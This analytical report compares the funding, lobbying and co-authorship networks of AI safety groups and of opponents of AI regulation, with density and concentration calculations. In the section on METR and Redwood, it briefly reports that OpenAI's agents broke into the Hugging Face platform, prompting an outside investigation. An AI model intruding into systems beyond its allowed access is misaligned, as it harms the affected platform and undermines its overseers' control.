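Hired lobbying firms are the main source of ties between clients. Issue One found that six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Of these, 31 worked at firms that represented at least two of the six. The other 293, about nine in ten, created no tie within the group.

Andreessen Horowitz shares lobbyists with several other organizations. Bruce Mehlman lobbies for it and for clients including IBM, the Technology CEO Council and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. The lobbying firm BGR Group works for Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and the data company Databricks. Andreessen Horowitz would therefore connect Mehlman's clients to BGR's on a map of shared lobbyists.

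Sharing a lobbying firm is weak evidence of an alliance, because these firms sell access and expertise to many clients. The Alpine Group, for example, represents both Palantir, which sells AI software to the government, and the Recording Industry Association of America. The evidence is stronger when the same lobbyists work on the same bill for clients with the same recorded position.

Some of the work doesn't appear in public records. The defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for help with its AI messaging, but Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

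### The campaign of 2024

About six months after its story about Open Philanthropy's fellows, Politico described a "new influence web" on the other side. IBM and Meta led what it called a loosely coordinated campaign, joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

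Politico credited the campaign with changing minds in Congress. In 2023, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI. A year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he said he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He said requiring licences for the most advanced models would be "the wrong path".

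The timing fits Politico's explanation, but these quotations don't show why the two men held their views. A careful legislator could ask Lieu's question without prompting from IBM. Similar caution applies to Politico's earlier suggestion that Open Philanthropy's fellows had steered Congress's attention towards the risk of extinction.

The two articles are useful to compare because the same news organisation looked at both sides. It found rich donors, advocacy and close contact with lawmakers on each side, and described both in terms of webs and networks, but it didn't count the ties in either. "Loosely coordinated" suggests that the opponents were less organised, but it is a reporter's impression, and sociologists have described the climate counter-movement as both loose and "very tight".

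Koch's presence also links this network to the climate counter-movement, since the Koch family foundations were among that movement's main funders. The link is not very surprising, because donors who support free-market groups across many issues will be involved in most campaigns against regulation.

### Andreessen Horowitz at the White House

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) spends roughly a seventh as much on lobbying as Meta, yet it seems to have the best access. White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm first when they consider moves that affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). They call Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. He used to be deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee, according to *Collin McCune*, a page on a16z's website.

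The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government, reports that Bloomberg also found Andreessen Horowitz had helped influence the contents of President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. One unnamed former White House official said that McCune had veto power over any proposal on AI. That claim is extraordinary, and it should carry less weight than the account of who gets the first call, which came from several current and former aides.

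The firm also has personal ties to the government. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner there for four years, was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026. David Sacks said Krishnan would continue to help as an outside adviser. Marc Andreessen sits on a White House advisory council with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle, according to Issue One.

Researchers who count a board seat as a tie on the AI safety side should count these council seats too. The four executives would create six ties, one for each pair of companies among Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle. But the president chose the members, so the ties partly reflect whom the White House wanted on the council.

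Access of this kind hardly affects network density. A call from the White House links the firm to the government but not to other companies. A very sparse network could still get the policies it wants if one member has access to the president.

### Trade associations and think tanks

Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reports that Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network, which planned to spend money against AI regulation in New York. The state's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision at the time. The group probably belongs in the network against AI regulation, although Transformer doesn't name the bill it opposed.

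The AI Infrastructure Coalition, founded in November 2025, is easier to trace but doesn't yet qualify. Tanglis and O'Grady list Meta, Microsoft, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, ExxonMobil, Duke Energy and the data centre operator QTS among its members. Former members of Congress Kyrsten Sinema and Garret Graves lead it. Its stated aim is to shape policy on AI infrastructure, which isn't a position on preemption or on a named AI bill. Including it would add 21 ties among those seven companies, one of which would link Andreessen Horowitz to ExxonMobil because both want more power plants and data centres.

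Membership in the older Data Center Coalition is weak evidence of opposition to AI regulation. The coalition has many of the same members, plus OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting every member as an opponent would wrongly put Anthropic in the opposing network, when it belongs to the coalition because it needs electricity.

Lobbying data are less useful for judging whether six other groups work against AI regulation. NetChoice, TechNet and Chamber of Progress are trade associations for technology companies. The American Edge Project is an advocacy group, and the Abundance Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation are think tanks. Issue One reports that TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000, but these totals don't show who the two groups' members are or which AI bills the groups opposed.

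Each of the six needs a recorded position and a list of funders before it can go on the map. Trade associations' funders are easier to identify, because members pay dues and the associations often publish their member lists. Think tanks are harder because researchers have to search foundations' tax returns for grants to them, as Brulle did, and would miss most gifts from individuals and companies.

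Leaving these groups out could change any density figure considerably, because a single funder behind all six would add 15 ties.

### Who acted together?

Joint campaigns on particular laws are better evidence of cooperation than a shared lobbyist. The first case is the campaign against SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the largest AI models. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz "masterminded" the campaign and that the investor Ron Conway was also involved. Transformer is sympathetic to AI safety and calls many of the campaign's claims false or misleading. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

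In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed the executive order that Andreessen Horowitz had helped to shape. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws, but a president can't cancel those laws by decree. Issue One therefore overstates the order's effect when it says that it "imposed a moratorium on AI regulation".

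The table sets these campaigns beside others for which journalists have named the participants.

| Campaign | Participants named |
|---|---|
| Push against strict federal rules, 2024 | IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, Charles Koch |
| Opposition to SB 1047, 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway |
| American Innovators Network, 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Leading the Future, from 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, Perplexity, Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale |
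| Executive order on state laws, December 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz |

Andreessen Horowitz took part in all five campaigns, so all ten possible pairs share a participant. Without the firm, only one pair does, and the network's density falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The remaining link is Conway, who worked against SB 1047 and later gave money to a Leading the Future affiliate. Critics attribute the same structure to AI safety, with one rich funder connecting the network.

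The lists are incomplete, though, and they probably exaggerate Andreessen Horowitz's role because they draw on reporting about the firm. Adding Meta, which also publicly opposed SB 1047, links that campaign to the push in Washington and raises the figure without the firm to 0.2. OpenAI opposed the bill as well. A complete list of everyone who signed a letter or testified against SB 1047 or for the ten-year ban would add more links that don't depend on one company.

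Conway is also hard to place on either side because he owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If an investment counted as a tie, he would connect the campaign against SB 1047 to Anthropic, which thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

### Disagreements among the opponents

The opposing network agrees on preemption more than on anything else. Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as the voice of "little tech", meaning start-ups and small developers. In its *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, McCune says that big institutions had been in Washington for a long time, while nobody spoke specifically for smaller builders. Large and small companies do have different interests here, because a large company can afford lawyers to comply with fifty sets of state rules and a start-up may not be able to. Andreessen made this argument a month before the December order, writing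 that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer".

However, the firm manages $90 billion, which makes it an unusual spokesman for small business, and it works with large technology companies despite the division it describes. It belongs to the AI Infrastructure Coalition with Google, Meta and Microsoft, and took part in the 2024 campaign that IBM and Meta led.

The companies divide differently over chip policy. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. Nvidia, which sells chips around the world, lobbied on export controls. Axios lists these topics without the companies' positions, but the act would help American companies that buy chips and restrict Nvidia. A cloud provider could reasonably want this law and still oppose safety rules for AI models.

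According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, OpenAI's Sam Altman first came to Washington in favour of broad AI regulation, but the company later tried to avoid it. OpenAI therefore belongs on different sides of this comparison in different years.

The industry also has opponents on the political right. Issue One notes that Republican lawmakers, conservative think tanks and the commentator Steve Bannon have criticised the administration's closeness to technology billionaires. A map that assigned every conservative organisation to the network against AI regulation would include some of that network's loudest critics.

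### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

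The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since outside audits go beyond self-policing if the auditors are independent and can publish their findings.

Signing the accord doesn't change which side a company is on, because the opposing network works against new binding rules and a voluntary promise creates none. A company can accept audits to improve safety, to make binding rules seem unnecessary, or both. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The companies' response to that would be much better evidence of whether they oppose binding rules, especially if the resulting law also overrode state rules.

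By December 2026, the companies' records on binding rules still differed sharply. Anthropic was funding groups that support such rules, while Meta was financing state campaigns against them. OpenAI's president, who represented the company at the accord meeting, had put $25 million into Leading the Future with his wife and then declined to give the rest, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A map that counted joint signatures as ties would connect all these companies directly and show Anthropic as close to Meta as Google is.

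## What does the AI safety network look like by the same measures?

Most of the money in the AI safety network consists of grants from foundations to nonprofits, so a map of it looks more like Brulle's map of climate funders than like the opposing network's lobbying and super PAC records.

### The funders

The table shows estimates of what six grantmakers gave to AI safety in 2025, based on the funders' grant lists, announcements and information from their staff. Some estimates are rough, and a few grants may appear twice because one funder passed money to another.

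| Funder | What it is | AI safety giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and other donors | $400 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | Over $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's main channel for grants | $35 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million |
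| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million |
| Manifund | Open platform where many individuals choose grants | $6 million |

Coefficient gave about 74% of the $541 million total, and the sum of squared shares is 0.57. The total leaves out governments, the Future of Life Institute and the AI companies' own safety teams. If together they spent about $260 million, which is plausible, including them would bring Coefficient's share below half.

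Coefficient directs money from other donors as well as from Moskovitz and Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. If its AI safety grants had the same mix of donors, the couple supplied about $320 million, or 59% of the six funders' total. If all the other donors' money went to AI safety, the couple's share was about 37%. Treating Coefficient as one donor can therefore exaggerate how concentrated the funding is, as treating Donors Trust as one donor does on the climate map.

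The $400 million also isn't a political budget. Coefficient spent $157 million on technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. The map excludes research groups that take no position on bills.

The best source of visible ties is Coefficient Giving's public grants database, which lists 226 grants for 2025 in the two funds that cover AI safety. One of those funds also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. The database is probably incomplete, because Coefficient counts more than 200 grants in technical AI safety alone, which would leave very few for policy and training. It still shows far more than the companies in the opposing network disclose about their policy spending. If every grant went to a different recipient, projection would turn the 226 grants into 25,425 ties between recipients.

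Manifund made 234 grants in the same year, totaling about $6 million. By the same arithmetic, it could create 27,261 ties, more than Coefficient could with 67 times as much money.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe Coefficient as the field's main grantmaker from soon after 2016, with $330 million in grants by 2023. Coefficient gave more than that in 2025 alone.

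Other funders are now growing quickly. Longview's published total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, so it moved about three times as much money in six months as in all of the previous year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Only part of that is for AI resilience, the foundation's programme on AI risks. If the programme becomes a major safety funder, its money will come from the value of OpenAI, whose president helped to finance Leading the Future.

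### METR and Redwood

Some groups avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking money from the companies they examine. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can't take donations from employees of the leading AI companies either. Before that rule, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that the group was open to gifts from some of those employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

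METR also doesn't name Coefficient among its funders. It received its first large grant through the Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organiser TED. It now lists supporters such as the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but also Longview, Schmidt Sciences and donors who followed recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. On a map of shared funders, METR would therefore keep its ties to other safety groups even if a researcher removed Coefficient. Having many funders makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives METR more ties on the map.

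METR relies on AI companies for free access to their models, which it needs for its work. A map of grants would not show this tie.

Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, fits the critics' description more closely. Coefficient granted it $36,566,000 in November 2025. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI developer platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. METR's staff list now also includes Greenblatt, which links the two groups.

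Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger has an obvious interest in that view, but METR's funders are mostly philanthropic too. The alternative in this case would have been investigators on OpenAI's payroll.

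### Ties to Anthropic

The strongest evidence for the density charge is the number of safety funders who invested early in Anthropic. The company's May 2021 announcement of its $124 million funding round named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Macroscopic Ventures, also took part. These investors are behind four of the six funders in the table above. If a shared investment counts as a tie, Anthropic links six of the 15 possible pairs of funders, a density of 0.4.

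An investment matters more than a shared conference or a former job, because the investor gains when the company does. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved $500 million of their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. It estimates Moskovitz's stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, a range too wide to show how much of his fortune depends on Anthropic.

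On the other side, Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* notes. The largest donors to each political network therefore own part of a leading AI company.

Family and career ties, as well as investments, connect the network. Holden Karnofsky built Open Philanthropy's AI programme, is married to Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic in 2025. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he used to be an unpaid adviser to METR and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He has therefore had ties to the largest safety funder, the best-known independent evaluator and two of the companies it evaluates.

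Three of Coefficient's longest-serving AI strategists also left in 2025. Ajeya Cotra went to METR and Tom Davidson to the research group Forethought. Transformer's *Anthropic*, which lists political donations by the company's employees, includes the third, Joe Carlsmith. These moves fit Bass's complaint about the network, but they also resemble the careers of Targeted Victory's former executives. Specialists in a small field have few places to work, so a base rate for such moves would have to come from another field of similar size.

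The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, so not everyone who leaves goes to a safety group or Anthropic. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and its past funding supports that: most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. But Smith also calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for new AI wealth. Anthropic's shareholders could become its largest source of money within a few years.

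TNW argues that this would make outside scrutiny of AI companies depend on those companies' share prices, since a crash would cut the budgets of the groups doing the scrutiny. The argument is sound for groups that rely on such grants, but most of the money hasn't arrived.

People in the AI safety field disagree about Anthropic and OpenAI despite their close ties. Campos and Schiff report that one part of the field sees the two companies as more careful than rivals such as Meta, while another blames them for speeding up the race they warn about. The field has also argued for years over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped the company grow, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. Network density doesn't capture these disagreements, because it counts a grant as a tie whether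 or not people in the field approve of it.

### Public First

Public First, the AI safety network's counterpart to Leading the Future, consists of a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action and three super PACs. Citation Needed names Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, as the leader of Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. The third super PAC, also called Public First, hasn't spent anything directly on candidates and passes most of its money to the other two. These four should count as one node, as Leading the Future's seven entities do.

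Transformer tracks the super PACs' federal filings on separate pages titled *Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The table shows how many millions of dollars each PAC had received by 30 September 2026.

| Super PAC | Total received | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC | From other listed donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4.91 | 1.00 | – | 3.91 |
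| Jobs and Democracy PAC | 20.74 | 15.40 | 4.05 | 0.25 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | 8.41 | 7.94 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| All three | 34.06 | 24.34 | 4.35 | 4.32 |

Excluding transfers between super PACs, the three received $29.7 million, about 82% of it from Public First Action. The lists of top donors don't account for roughly $1 million of Jobs and Democracy PAC's income.

Anthropic employees gave $3.36 million, or 78% of the money from other listed donors. Chief executive Dario Amodei and engineer Peter Lofgren gave about $1 million each. Other large donors included Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, who gave $250,000. Todor Markov of Meta gave $100,000 across two of the committees. The Brockmans' node doesn't include OpenAI, so employees' gifts to Public First shouldn't count as gifts from their employers either.

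The records also list at least one donor under two versions of his name, a problem that grouping these donors by employer would hide. Transformer lists six donations totaling $790,000 from Anthropic researcher Daniel Ziegler to a committee called Dream NYC. Three are under "Daniel Ziegler" and three under "Ziegler Daniel". A program that counted him as two people would make the money look less concentrated than it was.

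Anthropic employees also made many small gifts directly to candidates. Eighty of their contributions went to Alex Bores and 69 to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. The company also has a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which takes voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and supports candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer's *AnthroPAC* reports that the committee had taken in $403,937 by mid-October. Many large companies have such a committee, so AnthroPAC is weak evidence that Anthropic's political giving is unusual.

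### Who is behind Public First Action?

Public First Action announced on 30 June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic had given $20 million by then and gave another $20 million in July. If the announced total is accurate, the group had raised at least $100 million by the end of July, up to 40% of it from Anthropic.

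Nobody outside the group knows who gave most of the rest. If the total is exactly $100 million, the sum of squared shares would be about 0.16 if the other $60 million came from a great many small donors, and 0.52 if it all came from one billionaire. No foundation in the table of safety funders appears among the super PACs' listed donors, but the people behind those foundations could have given to Public First Action without leaving a public record. Transformer pointed out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Cohen told the publication that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard", which is true in American politics, but the group's funding is still hard to measure.

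Anthropic barred the group from using the company's first $20 million donation to influence federal elections. Most journalists missed this condition at first, and those at Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer assumed the money would pay for election advertising. In the spring, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction, which Anthropic disclosed only after Transformer asked about the law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. In July, Anthropic said that the bar covers both of its donations and extends to state and local elections.

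Even with the condition, Anthropic's money can increase the group's election spending. Tax rules stop a 501(c)(4) from making election work its primary activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending. Public First Action had sent $24.3 million to its super PACs by the end of September, so on that reading it needed to spend more than $24.3 million on other things. Anthropic's $40 million could cover all of that. Each dollar that Anthropic contributes to public education therefore lets the group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections.

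Education is also hard to distinguish from electioneering. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement doesn't necessarily count as political activity because it didn't tell viewers how to vote.

In the same article, Transformer called Public First "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". Later spending has undermined that judgement. The super PACs had spent $3.48 million at the time and $26.4 million by the start of December, with 57% of that total spent on Bores.

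Molly White told Michigan Public that the fight between the two political networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". This is a real alternative to seeing Public First as an arm of effective altruism, since Anthropic may gain if stricter rules burden its competitors more than itself. But rivalry doesn't explain gifts from a Berkeley researcher or from people who work at Google and Meta very well, and it can't be tested against the undisclosed money until someone identifies the donors.

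### Who writes papers together?

Researchers have formally measured one part of the AI safety network, its scientific papers. For *Mind the Gap*, published in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or on AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and discrimination. They linked authors who had written a paper together and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

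Their main result is that 83.1% of ties join two authors on the same side of the divide. With two sides of similar size, chance alone would produce about half. Safety authors have 73.5% of their ties with other safety authors, and ethics authors have 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors, so safety researchers are only slightly more inward-looking.

The 83.1% is probably too high. It matches the two separate figures exactly if every author in the calculation is assigned to one side, but 51% of the authors had written on both subjects. An author who had worked only on one side could never share a paper with someone who had worked only on the other, because the paper's keywords would count towards both of their scores. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned some mixed authors to a side. Because those labels come from the same papers that create the ties, people who write together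 automatically get similar labels. Shuffling the labels at random removes this effect from the comparison networks but not from the real one, which makes the divide look wider than it is.

The study also measures separation by distance. If d is the average number of steps between two authors along the shortest path, the gap between safety (S) and ethics (E) is

Δ = d(S,E) − [d(S,S) + d(E,E)]/2.

A positive value means that authors in different fields are farther apart than authors in the same field. The average distances were similar, but the full distribution shifted slightly and consistently towards longer paths between the fields. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

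The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics fields. The figure was 52.9% when the researchers kept the network but shuffled the field labels, so the same people would lie on most of the shortest paths between almost any two groups of authors. It was 38.3% when the researchers rewired the ties but kept each author's number of ties the same. The network does rely on a few people more than chance predicts, but only about five of the 58 percentage points have to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

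Roytburg and Miller call these connections extremely fragile because, after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1% carried none of the paths. But the share also fell to zero in both kinds of randomised network, so their results don't show that the drop is unusual.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller study by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, maps 200 AI safety papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of these authors belong to one connected group, which the students take as a sign of a "generally densely connected community". But this doesn't show that the network is dense, because connecting 95% of the authors takes as few as 1,723 ties out of 1.6 million possible pairs, a density of about 0.001.

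The way the students chose papers also makes a connected network more likely. They started with landmark papers and expanded the list partly by searching for other work by prominent researchers, which adds papers that share authors with those already included. One commenter suggested adding the output of training programmes such as MATS, which would bring the total to 400 or 500 papers. Another noted that one paper in the set alone has about 5,000 citations. The students agreed that they should test a larger set and a comparison field, but the published version includes neither, nor does it include a null model.

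Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions in the sample but ranked well below elite universities in centrality, because their researchers mostly wrote with colleagues. Authors with more than one affiliation made up under 10% of the total but over 60% of the most central quarter, and many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. If these findings hold in a larger sample, people who change jobs do connect the field, as the critics say, although the companies themselves are fairly closed.

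Neither study can show who funds the network or what its members want from Congress. Two people can co-write a paper on testing AI models and disagree about preemption, and a donor who pays both their salaries won't be listed as an author. Company researchers who publish safety work count as part of the field even when their employer lobbies against binding rules. The opposing network's super PACs and trade associations don't publish at these conferences, so researchers can't measure them the same way.

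## Which network is denser when both are measured the same way?

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures the density of both networks with one method. The comparisons below are illustrations, calculated from the filings, grant lists and announcements described above. The AI safety network looks denser than its opponents' network under some reasonable measurement choices and less dense under others.

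Citation Needed's *Networks* applies one definition to both sides. Committees form a coordinated network if they share operatives, donors and goals and pass money among themselves, and both Leading the Future and Public First qualify. But this yes-or-no label can't show which network is denser, and the money totals listed with it are less complete for Public First. Public First's super PACs appear to have raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million, so about $11.6 million of income is almost certainly missing. By these totals, Leading the Future took in eight times as much as Public First. With Transformer's later figures for Public First, it took in about 2.6 times as much.

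Transformer's tracker is more complete and processes both sides' federal filings in the same way. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, it groups committees into "ecosystems" when they share funding networks. This grouping works well for following money, but using it to test density would be circular because the committees in each group were chosen for their shared funding.

*The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, uses one method to analyse the comments that technology companies, investors, universities and civil society groups sent the White House for its 2025 AI Action Plan. It compares the groups' positions rather than the ties between them. Its material could still help with a density study, because it identifies organisations by what they told the government instead of by who funds them.

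### How concentrated is the political money?

Super PACs are the easiest place to start because both sides have them and both file with the FEC. Of the $75.85 million that outside donors gave Leading the Future's committees, Andreessen and Horowitz supplied 65.9% and the Brockmans 33.0%. The sum of the squared shares is about 0.54 (0.659² + 0.330²). The other three donors gave too little to change the result.

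Later filings give no reason to revise that figure. Transformer records that the lead committee had $51.1 million at the end of March. It then sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission and finished June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its balance fell by slightly less than the $20 million it gave away, so it probably received no large new gift, unless it spent the money just as quickly. By mid-October, Think Big had received $24.5 million from the lead committee, $500,000 from Ron Conway, and almost nothing else (Transformer's *Think Big*).

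How donors are grouped affects the sum of squares more than the later filings do. Counting Andreessen, Horowitz and each of the Brockmans as four separate donors halves it to 0.27. Adding the affiliates' receipts to the lead committee's without removing the transfers counts some money twice, which raises the total to at least $120 million and lowers the sum of squares to 0.35. Stan reports that Greg Brockman no longer plans to give the Brockmans' second $25 million, which would have lowered the correct sum of squares only to 0.49.

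Public First's three super PACs received $29.7 million from outside their own group, 82% of it from Public First Action. That nonprofit is an affiliate that passes on other people's money, so it is wrong to count it as a donor. Doing so would give a sum of squared donor shares of 0.67, higher than Leading the Future's. It would be equally wrong to count Leading the Future's lead committee as a donor, which would make it the source of 98% of Think Big's income.

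We can't tell from the filings whose election money is more concentrated, because that depends on who gave Public First Action the $24.3 million it sent to the super PACs. Under Anthropic's condition, officially none of it came from the company. The sum of squares for the super PACs is below 0.01 if the money came from thousands of small donors and 0.67 if one person gave all of it. Leading the Future's figure of 0.54 is within that range.

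The same calculation can include the two nonprofits. If its announced total is accurate, Public First Action had raised at least $100 million by the end of July, including $40 million from Anthropic. Another $5.4 million went directly to the super PACs. Leading the Future announced more than $140 million in April. Subtracting the gifts in its filings and the Brockmans' unpaid $25 million leaves up to $39 million from undisclosed donors, most of it presumably in Build American AI.

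The table shows the sum of squared shares for each operation under four assumptions about the undisclosed money.

| Where the undisclosed money came from | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Many small donors | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| One new donor | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| The largest named donor | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Which network's funding is more concentrated depends on who gave Public First its undisclosed money. Leading the Future is more concentrated if that money came from many small donors, but Public First is if it came from one large donor. Ignoring the undisclosed money is the worst option, because it makes Public First look as if a single company funds it. That company announced its gifts, and any other large donors did not.

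The last row is an outer limit. There is no evidence that Anthropic secretly gave more than $40 million, but its founders could have given their own money. Counting them and the company as one donor would be a judgment call, as it was with Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The two operations are close on a simpler measure, the largest named donor's share of all the money. Andreessen and Horowitz account for about 43% of one and Anthropic for about 38% of the other.

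### Money for research and think tanks

Funding for AI safety research should be compared with funding for the think tanks and advocacy groups that oppose AI rules. It shouldn't be compared with super PAC donations, which pay for different things and usually come from different budgets.

The six safety grantmakers have a sum of squares of 0.57 if Coefficient Giving is counted as one donor. This falls to 0.37 if Moskovitz and Tuna supplied $320 million of Coefficient's $400 million and many smaller donors supplied the rest. Still counting Coefficient as one donor, but adding a plausible $260 million from governments, the Future of Life Institute and the companies' own safety teams, gives a sum between 0.26 and 0.36, depending on how many funders that money came from. In all these cases, the field still has one dominant source of money.

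No equivalent list exists for the opposing side. Someone would have to compile the funders of the Abundance Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation and the American Edge Project from tax returns and voluntary disclosures, and nobody has done this for AI work. The total would also need to include what companies spend on in-house policy staff. If a few companies account for most of that spending, leaving it out would make the opposing money look more scattered than it is.

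The closest substitute that has been measured is the group of foundations that funded opposition to climate policy. Brulle and colleagues found that the top 38 foundations gave 67% of the traced grants and the top 10% gave 94%. If those 38 gave equal amounts, the sum of squared shares is about 0.01. The most unequal split that fits both percentages gives about 0.41. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, since the researchers named several dominant foundations rather than one.

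AI safety philanthropy is probably more concentrated than the foundation money behind the climate counter-movement, which is the best result for the critics. I wouldn't put much weight on it, though, because the climate figures cover sixteen years and the safety figures cover only one, and a longer period usually includes more donors. The climate figures also leave out the 74% of contributions from unidentified sources, and whatever coal companies and utilities spent directly.

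### Density changes with the list of bodies

Leading the Future's density depends on how a researcher treats its affiliates. Citation Needed's page lists five bodies: the lead committee, Think Big, American Mission, Building the Future and Build American AI. Each of the five named donors gave directly to just one of these bodies, so if each body is counted separately, 5 of 25 possible ties exist, a density of 0.20.

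The lead committee then passed money to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI. If those transfers also tie each of its three donors to these groups, the network has 14 of 25 possible ties, a density of 0.56. American Mission Florida should also be on the list, because Axios reported that it received $3 million. With six bodies, the network has 5 of 30 possible ties (0.17) without the transfers and 17 of 30 (0.57) with them.

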